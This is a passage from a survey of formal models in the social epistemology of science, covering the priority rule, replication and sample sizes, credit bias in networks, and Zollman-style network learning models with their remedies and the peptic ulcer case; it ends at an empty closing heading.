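Romero objects that the winner contributes everything only if the winning result is correct. If it might be wrong, a second team that gets the same result makes a valuable contribution by giving a reason to believe the first, but the priority rule gives that team almost no credit.

His evidence that this matters comes from attempts to repeat published experiments. In a large psychology project, only about 39% of findings replicated. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies and succeeded with 11%. The studies that failed had been cited about as often as those that replicated, so their authors had received credit anyway. Yet direct replications make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences.

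One reply is that researchers should confirm their own results before publishing. Romero answers that this takes time that the rule does not reward, and that a laboratory may repeat its own mistake. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in all, that seemed to show extrasensory perception, but few of his colleagues were convinced.

Another reply, which Kitcher suggested in a later book, is that rivals will check famous results because refuting one should bring glory. But failed replications are hard to publish, partly because standard statistics treat a negative result as inconclusive. When three laboratories failed to reproduce one of Bem's effects, the journal that had published his paper rejected theirs on the grounds that it did not accept replications.

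Romero's objection is strongest for experimental fields that rely on statistics. He accepts that the winner may well contribute everything in the historical cases from mathematics and physics that Merton had in mind. He also does not deny that the priority rule spreads researchers over new projects. But he argues that checking old results is also a project, and that the rule leaves too few people to do it.

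### Smaller samples

The priority rule may also make the original findings less reliable. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated scientists who compete to be the first to publish a statistically significant result on a question. Each scientist has a typical sample size. A larger sample makes her more likely to detect a real effect but takes longer to collect, so a rival may publish first. The habits of scientists who earn more credit become more common over time. When the rewards for priority were high, the population evolved toward smaller samples.

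Small samples make a literature less reliable. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and 5% of the false ones pass the test by luck. That gives 40 false findings. If samples are large enough to detect 80% of real effects, there are also 160 true findings, and a fifth of what scientists publish is wrong. If samples are large enough to detect only 40%, there are 80 true findings, and a third is wrong. This happens without anyone cheating, and each scientist may know that a larger study would be better.

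Structural biology provides some evidence that real scientists behave this way. According to Kellogg Insight, Hill and Stein found that teams working on the most competitive proteins deposited their results two months faster than teams working on lower-priority ones, and that their work was significantly worse. This is worrying for Strevens's argument because the most competitive problems tend to be the ones people most want solved.

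Tiokhin and colleagues found two changes that reduced the harm. One was to increase the resources needed to set up each study, which makes running many small ones less attractive. The other was to give more credit to teams that come second. The publishers PLOS and eLife have introduced such "scoop protection", though Tiokhin told Biocompare that it is "no panacea".

Scoop protection also affects how researchers divide themselves between programs. In the example with 40 researchers, giving the runner-up half the winner's reward moves the split from 31–9 to 28–12, which is slightly better for the community than the split under pure priority. So a field might be able to reward careful work more generously without losing the diversity that Strevens values. But the example leaves out sample sizes, and Tiokhin's model was not built to study rival programs, so nobody has shown that a field would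 get both benefits at once.

### Credit for the well connected

The models so far assume that everyone knows who was first, which is not always true. In 1935 the philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists were more interested in the question, and he got the credit.

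Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, use this case to argue that a community awards credit through many individual decisions. Each scientist credits whomever they hear of first, and prestige goes to the person most of them name. The priority rule can therefore reward the wrong person even if everyone sincerely follows it.

Their simulation has a network of 100 scientists in which newcomers tend to form links with people who already have many. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same moment. The others then learn of it one by one, in random order, each from the nearest person in the network who already credits somebody. A discoverer who wins over two-thirds of the community gets the prestige; otherwise the contest is a tie. When one social group entered the field before another, its members won 42.3% of the contests between the groups and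 lost 16.7%, although the two groups were equally good at science.

Rubin and Schneider then let old scientists retire and new ones enter. If the later group grew to half the field, its disadvantage soon disappeared and even reversed for a while. If it grew to only 10%, and scientists strongly preferred to form links within their own group, the disadvantage could last indefinitely. This result undermines Strevens's suggestion that the rule is fair because it rewards people in proportion to what they contribute.

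They also argue that unequal credit disturbs the division of labor. In another simulation, new researchers chose between two programs based partly on how often members of their own group had recently won credit there. The community started at the best split, 70 to 30, and quickly moved away from it.

This last result is less convincing than the others because Rubin and Schneider do not report a comparison run in which connections made no difference to credit. The community might have left the best split anyway. Under their formulas for success, researchers who shared rewards equally and had even chances of credit when both programs succeeded would settle at a 90 to 10 split. The simulation does show members of each group gathering where their group gets more credit, which Strevens's model cannot represent.

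### Why credit seekers might still share

Strevens has argued in later work that if only the first to finish gets credit, a scientist should hide her partial results from her rivals. In his view, credit seekers would all be willing to sign a contract that obliged everyone to share, but without one, sharing is not in any individual's interest.

Heesen disagrees in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017). ("Communism" was Merton's name for the norm that scientists share their work.) Heesen's model treats a research problem as a series of stages. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it and collect credit for it now, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next one. Secrecy is risky because a rival may publish the same stage first, leaving her with neither the credit nor the head start. In a technical companion to the article, Heesen proves that if the credit for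 each stage is proportional to its difficulty, the only stable outcome is for everyone to publish every stage. A scientist who kept a stage secret while the others published would expect less credit.

The proof assumes that the field gives proper credit for partial results. If journals accept only the finished solution, or whoever completes the last stage wins a large prize, scientists may do better by keeping their partial results secret. A scientist who hurries to publish each stage before her rivals also has the same reason to cut corners as the scientists in Tiokhin's simulation.

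Strevens's argument also doesn't show that science has the priority rule because the rule is efficient. *Intuitive credit attribution and the priority rule* reports three experiments in which participants in the UK read about priority disputes. In one, participants favored the first discoverer more strongly when they assigned credit than when they judged competence. The rule may have lasted partly because it feels right to people, regardless of how it affects the division of labor.

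Like Kitcher's model, Strevens's explains how a community with no planner can keep several approaches going. But it assumes that announced discoveries are correct and that credit goes to whoever made them.

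## Zollman's model: how sharing results can fix an error in place

The researchers in Kitcher's and Strevens's models know from the start how likely each approach is to succeed. In Kevin Zollman's 2007 model, researchers have to learn this by trying the approaches and seeing how their colleagues fare. Zollman found that such a community can do worse when everyone sees everyone's results, even though all its members report honestly and reason correctly from their evidence.

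Zollman took the mathematics of his model from economics and applied it to scientists. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*, had used it to study people who repeatedly choose between options of unknown value, such as farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop, and who learn from their own experience and their neighbors'.

### One round of the model

Zollman's model is a bandit problem with two options. The scientists know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is new and succeeds slightly more often than A, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either slightly above one half or the same amount below.

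In each round, as is usual in bandit simulations, agents whose credence in B is above 0.5 try it a fixed number of times, the others try A, and all agents update on their own and their neighbors' results. Zollman ended a run when every agent had chosen A, or when every agent was so confident in B that they were extremely unlikely to return to A (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*).

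The agents are simpler than real researchers in two ways. They never try the option they think is worse to learn more about it, and they draw conclusions only from results, not from what their neighbors choose. Bala and Goyal adopted both assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. Zollman also thinks the first is fairly realistic, because scientists are rewarded for present successes and prefer to leave risky experiments to others.

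Trials of A provide no evidence about B, so if everyone switches to A, credences stop changing and the community stays with A. Agents who wrongly favor B keep using it, and the evidence they collect corrects their mistake. The model's communities can therefore remain permanently wrong only by giving up on a new option that is actually better.

### One misleading batch

Suppose the agents think that B succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, and that one of them tries it ten times and succeeds three times. If the rate is 0.55, the probability of her exact sequence of results is 0.55³ × 0.45⁷. If it is 0.45, the probability is 0.45³ × 0.55⁷, which is larger by a factor of (0.55/0.45)⁴, or about 2.23. Her odds on B (her credence that B is better divided by her credence that it is worse) therefore fall by the same factor.

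If her credence was 0.8, her odds fall from 4 to 1.79 and her credence to 0.64, so she keeps using B. If it was 0.6, her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67 and her credence to 0.40, so she switches to A. Any agent whose credence was below about 0.69 will choose A after seeing only this batch. Even though B is the better option, an agent has a 10% chance of getting three successes or fewer.

Suppose that ten agents all have a credence of 0.6 and all use B. One of them gets three successes. The other nine get five each, a result that leaves the odds unchanged. In a complete network, everyone sees the bad batch, so all ten credences fall to 0.40. Everyone then switches to A, and nobody tests B again.

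In a cycle, only the unlucky agent and her two neighbors see the bad batch. These three switch to A, and the other seven continue with B. Each of the two neighbors still sees one colleague who uses B, and if that colleague later gets seven successes out of ten, the neighbor's credence returns to 0.6. Both of the unlucky agent's neighbors now use A, so she sees no new evidence about B until one of them goes back to it.

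An individual agent is more likely to be misled in the cycle than in the complete network. In the complete network, each agent sees all 100 trials and gives up on B if 48 or fewer succeed, which has a probability of about 10%. In the cycle, each agent sees 30 trials and gives up if 13 or fewer succeed, which has a probability of about 14%. But agents in the complete network all give up together, while the chance that all ten agents in the cycle give up in the first round is at most about 1%. They could still drop out one after another in later rounds, but by then those who stayed with B will have produced more evidence.

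### How likely lock-in is

In a complete network, everyone sees the same evidence, so the agent who starts out most confident in B remains the most confident. The community abandons B only if she does. We can estimate how likely that is from her odds against B, the reciprocal of her odds on B. Each success multiplies her odds against B by 9/11, and each failure by 11/9. Since B succeeds 55% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.55 × 9/11 + 0.45 × 11/9 = 1, so her odds against B stay the same on average.

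Over time, her odds against B must either rise to 1, at which point she gives up on B, or shrink toward 0. For the average to stay the same, the chance that they reach 1 must roughly equal the odds she started with. If her credence in B is 0.9, her odds against it are 0.1/0.9, so there is about an 11% chance that the whole community will abandon the better option. The true chance is somewhat lower because a bad batch usually pushes the odds past 1 rather than exactly to it, and much lower when a single batch contains a lot of evidence.

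If ten agents draw their starting credences at random between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives an average risk of about 11%. In simulations with ten agents, a success rate of 0.501 for B, and 1,000 trials per agent per round, the complete network finds the better option about 89% of the time, which is consistent with this estimate. The cycle finds it about 97% of the time.

The cycle does better because one run of unlucky results is less likely to make every agent give up on B. Suppose two agents each have a credence of 0.8. If they work separately, each has about a 25% chance of giving up on B, so the chance that both do is only about 6%. If they pool all their results, they make the same choice, and the chance that both give up is 25%. But when agents are completely separate, one who has given up never learns that the other is succeeding. In a cycle, agents see partly different evidence,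 but evidence for B can still spread from neighbor to neighbor.

### What the simulations found

Zollman compared cycles, wheels and complete networks of three to ten agents. He made the problem hard by giving B a success rate of 0.501, which the agents thought might be 0.499. It takes about a million trials for the typical error due to chance to shrink to half of B's advantage. The cycle was the most reliable network, and the complete network was the least reliable but by far the fastest. Rosenstock and colleagues call the cycle's greater reliability the "Zollman effect" and found that it appears only when the problem is this hard.

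The cycle and the wheel have different numbers of links, but the wheel also has a hub, while everyone in a cycle has an equal position. To check that the number of links mattered, Zollman also simulated every possible network of six agents. A connected network of that size has between 5 and 15 links. On average, networks with more links learned faster but reached the truth less often.

A hub's unlucky results can mislead a whole community because everyone sees them. Bala and Goyal describe an extreme case, in which infinitely many agents stand in a line. Each sees the results of her two neighbors and of five agents, called the Royal Family, whom everyone sees. All the agents begin with credences between 0.5 and about 0.6, and each tries B once in the first round. If all five members of the Royal Family fail, every agent has seen five failures and at most three successes. That is enough to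 make everyone switch to A for good, even though infinitely many agents have just tried B. If B's success rate is 0.55, the probability that all five fail is 0.45⁵, or about 1.8%.

Without the Royal Family, this infinite community is certain to find the better option. Some agents far apart on the line will have enough early luck to stay with B. Neighbors who see their results eventually switch to B, and then those neighbors' own neighbors do too. Bala and Goyal also simulated finite rings of agents without a Royal Family and found that the chance of failure fell rapidly as the rings grew.

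This kind of lock-in differs from simple copying. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* describes information cascades, in which people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. Suppose people take turns guessing whether a bag contains more red or more blue marbles, after each has privately drawn three. If the first three say red, a fourth who drew two blue marbles and one red should still say red, so nobody learns what she drew. The group can agree on the wrong color even when its combined draws point to the right one. Sharing the draws would solve that problem. In the network model, the agents already share their evidence, and they go wrong because that evidence is misleading.

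### Stubborn researchers

In 2010 Zollman published a version in which the agents know less. They do not know either option's success rate and consider every value between 0 and 1 possible. Each agent's belief about an option is a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. These work like counts of successes and failures she imagines having already seen. Her estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After each batch, she adds the real successes to α and the real failures to β.

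An agent who starts with α = β = 4 and sees 8 successes in 12 trials raises her estimate from 0.5 to 12/20, or 0.6. If she starts with α = β = 50, the same results raise it only to 58/112, or about 0.52. Beliefs with large starting numbers, which Zollman calls extreme, are hard to change but need not be far from the truth.

Agents can learn about both options in this version, but they can still get stuck on the worse one. Suppose an agent estimates the first option's success rate at 0.25 and the second's at 0.75, while the true rates are 0.8 and 0.75. She uses the second option, gets the results she expected, and never finds out that she has underestimated the first.

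In the simulations, the true rates were 0.5 and 0.499, each agent made 1,000 trials per round, and a run counted as a success only if everyone was using the better option after 10,000 rounds. When the agents drew their starting numbers from between 0 and 4, the cycle again did best and the complete network worst.

Zollman then made the agents more stubborn by raising the upper limit on the starting numbers. Little changed at a limit of 1,000, but at around 3,000 the three networks of seven agents performed almost equally well. At much higher limits, the order reversed. The complete network became the most reliable, because even a lot of misleading evidence no longer persuaded everyone to abandon an option. The cycle became less reliable, mostly because its members did not agree in time.

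A rough calculation shows why agreement takes so long. Suppose an agent's starting belief about an option has the weight of 7,000 trials, and her estimate is 0.2 too low. She has to see about 1.4 million trials of it before the error shrinks to 0.001, the difference between the two options. If only one of her neighbors uses that option, this takes about 1,400 rounds. In a cycle, several such agents may have to switch to the better option one after another.

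Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, in which scientists keep using rival approaches long enough to test them fairly and then reach agreement. Few links or stubbornness can each provide this, but together they can make disagreement last too long. Whether that counts as failure depends partly on the cutoff of 10,000 rounds, because a community that is still divided is still testing the better option and may yet adopt it, while one that has locked in on the worse option cannot. But if the choice is between medical treatments, some patients receive the worse one while the disagreement lasts.

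### Does the history of ulcers fit?

Zollman's motivating example was research on peptic ulcers. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* summarizes the standard history, in which researchers investigated two possible causes, stomach acid and bacteria, side by side from the second half of the 19th century until 1954. Then the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported finding no bacteria in their stomach linings, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well.

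According to this history, Palmer's study persuaded almost everyone to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall, frustrated that nobody believed them, drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics.

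Zollman treats Palmer's study as a misleading result that reached too many people. Each researcher was right to take a large and careful study seriously, but the field lost decades. He suggests the field might have done better if fewer researchers had read the study, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it. If both had been true, though, researchers might still be arguing about acid and bacteria.

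The main problem with this account is that there was little research on bacteria left for Palmer to stop. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word that included it.

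Radomski and colleagues also searched more widely for papers that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria. They found 10 from 1943–1953 and 13 from 1954–1964, with no visible drop after Palmer's study. Most of the earlier ten had nothing to do with the bacterial hypothesis. The searches covered only English-language work in one database, and software had assigned the subject labels to many of the papers, so they may have missed some research. But they would have to have missed a lot of papers for the standard history to be right.

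They attribute the decline to several causes. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. One influential theory held that infections in the teeth and tonsils caused ulcers, which led to dangerous and impractical treatments. Meanwhile, surgeons had success with an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion, and many doctors believed that stress was important. By the 1940s researchers were often weighing several causes at once, so they did not face a simple choice between acid and bacteria.

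The history also differs from the model in the kind of mistake Palmer made. In the model, results mislead only by chance, so more trials eventually correct them. Examining another thousand patients with the same stain would have misled doctors again. Correcting the mistake required someone to notice the problem with the method, and wide circulation makes that more likely. A paper from 1940 had already warned about staining methods, and Palmer cited it. Another difference is that evidence about bacteria kept arriving after people lost interest in the hypothesis. Researchers found bacteria in stomachs both before and after 1954, but they assumed the bacteria played no part in causing ulcers.

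Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example. The field would have to have been actively pursuing the better theory and then abandoned it mainly because a misleading result had spread widely. They argue that such results usually start a controversy, which keeps both theories under consideration. The model shows that full sharing could cause lock-in among researchers who behave like its agents, but the ulcer case does not show that this has ever happened.

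### Rules that work alone and fail together

A group can get stuck even if its members sometimes experiment with the option they think is worse, which Zollman's agents never do. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues imagine a psychologist who experiments less often when she has more colleagues, and this can happen to a group of people like her.

Suppose two people follow her rule, share all their results, and choose between two theories. Suppose also that by step 10, the better theory has failed every test and the worse one has succeeded at least once. At each later step *n*, each person tries the better theory again with probability 1/*n*². The chance that a given person never tries it again is (1 − 1/11²)(1 − 1/12²)(1 − 1/13²)…, which equals 10/11. The chance that neither person tries it again is (10/11)², or about 83%.

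A psychologist working alone would retest the better theory with probability 1/*n* at each step. By step 1,000, the chance that she had never gone back to it would be only 1%, and it would keep falling toward zero. She experiments less when she has colleagues, which may seem odd. Mayo-Wilson et al. point out that the same thing happens if she instead experiments less because she has seen more evidence, which is sensible.

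Partisans, who keep returning to a favorite theory, have the opposite problem. They can fail alone but succeed in a connected group that has a partisan for every theory. The best theory's partisan keeps testing it, so she and her neighbors come to estimate its worth accurately, and the neighbors start to use it too. Their own neighbors then see its results, and the theory spreads through the network in this way. Partisans also provide transient diversity, since they return to their favorites less and less often.

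Other rules work both alone and in groups where everyone follows them, but can fail when some members follow a different rule. A reinforcement learner gives each option a weight and chooses options in proportion to their weights, so if the weights are 3 and 5, she chooses the first option three times in eight. She then adds to each option's weight whatever payoffs she and her neighbors got from it. Suppose every payoff is between 1 and 2, and she has two neighbors who learn as she does and seven who always use an inferior option. In each round, the seven add at least 7 to that option's weight, while she and the other two add at most 6 to the other options' weights. So in the long run, she will choose the inferior option more than half the time.

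| Rule | Working alone | In a group that uses the same kind of rule | Among colleagues who never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a random theory with probability 1/*n*, however many colleagues there are | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Test random theories less often with more colleagues | Succeeds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Partisans, with at least one for every theory | Can fail | Succeed | Succeed if they are connected to one another |
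| Reinforcement learning | Succeeds | Succeeds | Can fail |

The partisans show that a group can succeed even if none of its members uses a rule that would work in every group. This makes it hard to judge a researcher's methods without looking at her colleagues. A partisan who holds on to an unpopular theory may be the only person testing it, but if no other theory has a partisan, her persistence can leave the whole group stuck with her theory.

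## When fewer links help, and other ways to keep rival theories alive

Zollman thought his result was general. In his 2007 paper he wrote that changing the gap between the two options altered the networks' speed and reliability, but never how the networks ranked on either measure. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by rerunning his simulation with success rates for option B from 0.501 to 0.7, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials, and communities of 4 to 100 agents. They compared the cycle with the complete network and ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

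With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was under 2 percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared when B succeeded 52.5% of the time or more. The advantage was also smaller in larger communities and larger when agents ran fewer trials per round. So fewer links help when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network to be more reliable than the cycle, but the cycle was still slower where it had lost its advantage.

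One round of results can mislead more badly when the batches are small or the options are close. If ten agents each test B 1,000 times and pool their results, the typical error due to chance is 0.005. That is five times B's advantage when its success rate is 0.501, but only half its advantage at 0.51 and a fifth at 0.525. With batches of 10, the typical error is 0.05, so an advantage of 0.01 is as hard to detect as an advantage of 0.001 is with batches of 1,000.

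Large communities are also safer because they are likely to include somebody who is very confident in B and keeps testing it. The reasoning about odds that gave ten agents an 11% risk of lock-in gives *N* agents a risk of about 1/(*N* − 1), or 1% for a hundred. This is close to the result of simulations with 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, where the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. At 1,000 trials per agent per round, the cycle requires about 198 million trials instead of 2 million, to avoid a mistake that happens in about 9 out of 1,000 runs of the complete network.

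This advantage of large groups depends on the agents starting out with very different opinions. If all 100 started with a credence of 0.6 in B, the first round of pooled results would have a 17% chance of turning them all against it. A large field whose members all trained in the same few departments may be closer to that case.

Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that cutting links is an odd remedy, because it keeps data from researchers exactly when good data are scarce. They would rather let everyone see all the data and make researchers slower to give up on a theory, or require more data before anyone accepts or rejects one.

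### Testing a theory one does not favor

A community can also keep rival theories alive by having researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulated eight agents who keep track of each option's average payoff. An agent usually picks the option with the better average, but with probability ε she picks the other one. The worse option always pays 0, while the better one pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9, so the better option often looks worse. When ε was low, agents in a cycle earned more than agents in a complete network. As ε rose, the complete network overtook the cycle.

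Suppose everyone has wrongly concluded that the better option is worse. If ε is 0.05, there is a 34% chance in each round that at least one of the eight agents tries it anyway, and in a complete network they all see the result. In a cycle, each agent sees only her own trials and those of two neighbors, so her chance of seeing one is 14%. If ε is 0.35, the chances rise to 97% in the complete network and 73% in the cycle. Agents who explore this much in a complete network are very unlikely to leave an option untested for long, so the extra links mostly give them more data.

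But an agent with an ε of 0.35 uses the option she considers worse in about a third of all rounds, even long after the question is settled. She can never get more than about 65% of what the better option would yield. Because exploring lowers the explorer's own returns so much, scientists tend to leave it to one another. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky research would sometimes improve results.

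Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model too, with average payoffs of up to 4 and a standard deviation of 3 as well as 9. The differences between the networks shrank as the better option became easier to recognize, whether agents explored a little or a lot. They ran only 100 simulations per setting this time, so they could have missed small differences.

### Reluctance to switch

Researchers can also keep a theory in use by being slow to leave it. In 2018 Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja added two kinds of caution to a model based on Zollman's. An agent with inertia abandons her theory only after the evidence has repeatedly favored its rival over a long period. An agent with a threshold switches only if the rival looks better by some margin. Frey and Šešelja suggest that such caution can stop a fully connected community from settling on one theory too early.

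Suppose again that B succeeds 55% of the time but, for all the agents know, might succeed only 45% of the time. By a rough calculation, a researcher with a credence of 0.8 in B has about a 25% chance of giving up on it if she switches as soon as A looks better. With a threshold that requires A to look 5% better than B, she stays with B until her credence falls to 0.26, which has only about a 9% chance of ever happening. But she would also stay longer with B if it were worse.

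Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, tested caution in a very different model. Each theory is a tree of arguments, and each argument is a hypothesis with some evidence for it. Agents start at the root and work outward. One agent needs 30 simulated days to explore an argument fully. As they explore, agents discover that arguments in one theory attack arguments in another, as when a study exposes a flaw in a rival's methods. A theory can defend an argument by defeating its attacker.

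The best theory is the one that agents can defend against every attack once they have explored everything. Early on, it may look worse than its rivals because nobody has found its defenses yet. These agents therefore go wrong because they haven't finished exploring, rather than because of unlucky results, as in Zollman's model.

Every few rounds, the agents compare theories by one of four standards. Caution made fully connected communities more efficient only when agents preferred the theory with the largest body of solid research. That standard probably favors whichever theory has already had the most work, so a neglected theory needs people who won't abandon it right away. When agents used other standards, or when the community had fewer links, caution either made no difference or did harm. A bandit model could not have shown this, because its agents judge theories only by their success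 rate.

In *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, Angere and Olsson (2016) argue that dense networks can do better if researchers share only what they are very sure of and don't keep passing on the same information.

### Five remedies and what they cost

A community converges prematurely when it agrees on an inferior option before testing the better one enough. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five possible safeguards: fewer links, more researchers, stronger starting beliefs, adaptive methods of learning, and weak ties between groups. They found that cutting links is only one of several ways to make a community more accurate, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

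Fewer links and stronger starting beliefs both mean more rounds of testing before people agree, while a larger community runs more trials in every round. In the simulations with a success rate of 0.501, going from ten agents to a hundred raised the complete network's reliability from about 89% to 99% but required ten times as many trials per round. A field that could hire ten times as many researchers might have better uses for them.

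*Group problem solving*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo 2024), gives figures for links, community size and ties between groups. Its agents start with the flexible beliefs of Zollman's 2010 model and choose between options that succeed 50% and 49% of the time, with one trial per round. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and, after 2,000 rounds, counted how many agents had learned which option was better.

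In communities of up to eight agents, fewer links were better. In communities of 12 or more, accuracy was highest with about 35% of all possible links. For 48 agents, that means each sees the results of about 16 colleagues. With 10,000 rounds, the best share fell to around 20%, or about nine colleagues, and communities of every size did better on average. But with the extra rounds, 48 agents make 480,000 trials instead of 96,000.

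The deadline probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Rosenstock and colleagues, who never found that more links made a community more reliable. Rosenstock's main simulations ran until the community settled, however long that took. Jonard and colleagues stopped theirs at a deadline, which penalizes large, sparse communities where the better option is still spreading.

They also show that average accuracy can hide a serious risk. In communities of 48 agents, about 80% were right on average whether 4% or 78% of the possible links existed. In the sparse communities, about 80% were right in a typical run, while in the dense ones everybody was right in about three-quarters of the runs and everybody was wrong in the rest. The sparse communities are safer if mistakes are hard to reverse, since they can still correct themselves.

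Jonard and colleagues divided 96 agents into tightly knit groups, then moved some of the links at random so that more of them ran between groups. Moving the first few links greatly improved accuracy. For groups of 12, 16 or 24, accuracy was highest when they moved about a tenth of the links, and fell when they moved more. Each group agrees quickly and may be wrong, but the groups make their mistakes separately, and the links between them let the groups that are right correct the others.

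Such ties may matter even more if the best option changes over time. In Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil's *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023), strong links carry information quickly and weak links carry it slowly. If conditions change fast enough, a community with only strong links does little better in the long run than if its members chose at random, because they all use the current best option and are slow to notice when it stops being the best. The best networks have one large, closely connected group and several smaller communities that make different choices and exchange information with it slowly. Under these conditions a community should never agree completely, so transient diversity would not be enough.

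### What a real field could adopt

A remedy that works in a simulation may be impossible or wrong in practice. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, start from how a single decision-maker should handle a bandit problem, by usually choosing the option that looks best, occasionally trying the others, and exploring less as evidence builds up. A community could agree to do the same, with everyone sharing all results and holding the same beliefs while a few laboratories always tested the less promising theories.

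Nobody can assign scientists their topics, though, and a laboratory with expensive equipment cannot easily change direction. Scientists also disagree about which theories are less promising. Wu and O'Connor therefore put most of their hopes in funding agencies, which could reserve a small share of their money for unpopular work and give long-term grants to the laboratories that do it. This works best in fields that depend on one or a few large funders.

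Another proposal is to award some research funding by lottery. In a typical scheme, reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept a few exceptional ones, and draw lots among the rest. Some unpopular ideas then get money even if the reviewers cannot agree on which ones deserve it.

Scientists who spend their careers on unlikely theories may get less credit, so Wu and O'Connor think they may deserve compensation. In medicine, testing an unlikely theory can also harm patients. A widely accepted rule of research ethics, called equipoise, allows doctors to enroll patients in a trial only if it is uncertain which treatment is better. If the profession as a whole has to be uncertain, a doctor can test a treatment that she herself doubts. But if the doctor herself has to be uncertain, a treatment that almost no doctor believes in may never get a trial, even when the community would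 learn a lot from one.

Wu and O'Connor are much less keen on limiting communication. Scientists want to share their work and are expected to, and slowing them down brings little benefit unless the problem is hard. If information moves too slowly, a field can also split permanently into camps. Wu and O'Connor make an exception for temporary isolation. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately, each with its own method, before they met to compare them. The images were very similar, and this agreement is better evidence than it would have been if the teams had watched one another work. But the teams were checking one result rather than keeping rival theories alive.

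Diversity sometimes has causes that nobody would want to encourage. Wu and O'Connor describe simulations in which a moderate tendency to discount unwelcome evidence helped a community, because people held on to their theories for longer. A stronger tendency permanently divided the community. In another model, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalized group, which listens to everyone. The dominant group therefore learns more slowly and tests more options for longer, which produces evidence that helps the marginalized group. Wu and O'Connor think the injustice does far more harm than the diversity does good. They recommend that the rest of the field start listening to the people it has ignored, who may already have found the better theory.

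### The wish to fit in

In most of these models, people act on what they believe. The bandit model in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds a preference for doing what one's neighbors do. The updated 2023 version cites a 1951 experiment in which people publicly went along with their peers' obviously wrong judgments about 30% of the time. Its medical examples are Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues, who did not adopt the practices he recommended to prevent infections in maternity wards, and English physicians, who rejected Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's advice to inoculate against smallpox.

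Conformity is harmful because it stops people from producing evidence. Suppose again that B's success rate is either 55% or 45%, A's is 50%, and a researcher would accept a success rate up to 3 points lower to match her colleagues. If they all use A, she tries B only if her credence that it is better is above 0.8. If researchers' credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half would try B without this pressure, but only a fifth will try it now. The 30% with credences between 0.5 and 0.8 think B is probably better but never test it.

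The model's agents generally became less likely to reach a correct consensus when they cared about conformity, and some communities stayed divided permanently. One network has two groups of six, joined by a single link. Everyone sees everyone else in her own group. If one group uses B and the other uses A, the person at A's end of the link sees good results for B. But five of her contacts use A and only one uses B, so she may stay with A, and then the rest of her group learns nothing about B. This is a problem for the semi-isolated groups that did well in Jonard and colleagues' simulations, because those groups depend on members with outside contacts to introduce better options.

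### Participants who want a particular answer

The models also assume that everyone wants to find the better option. In 2015 Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added biased agents, who only want to persuade the community of their own view. With these agents present, communities with more links did better.

Suppose, for example, that B succeeds 55% of the time, but two of ten researchers work for the maker of A and always report that B succeeds 45% of the time. If the ten form a cycle and both biased researchers are neighbors of the same honest one, she sees her own results and theirs, which average about 48%. She will tend to give up on B, and after that she sees only the biased reports. In a complete network where the eight honest researchers all use B, everyone sees an average of 53%. The complete network protects less well if most of the honest researchers have already switched to A. If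 only one of them still tests B, everyone sees an average of about 48%.

Cutting links to protect a field from bad luck can therefore make it more vulnerable to a sponsor. Diversity can also help the sponsor. Holman and Bruner showed in a 2017 paper that if scientists use different methods, an industry can fund those whose methods tend to give results it likes. This can work even if every scientist is honest. Sharing results is less of a defense here, because the industry's money has changed which studies get done.

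Scientific disagreement is useful to an industry even when the industry has funded none of the research. Wu and O'Connor note that tobacco companies publicized genuine, independent studies suggesting that smoking might be safe. The companies also funded research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Disagreement can help scientists test a theory properly, but it can also continue long after they have enough evidence, because someone profits from the delay.

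### How far simplified models apply to real science

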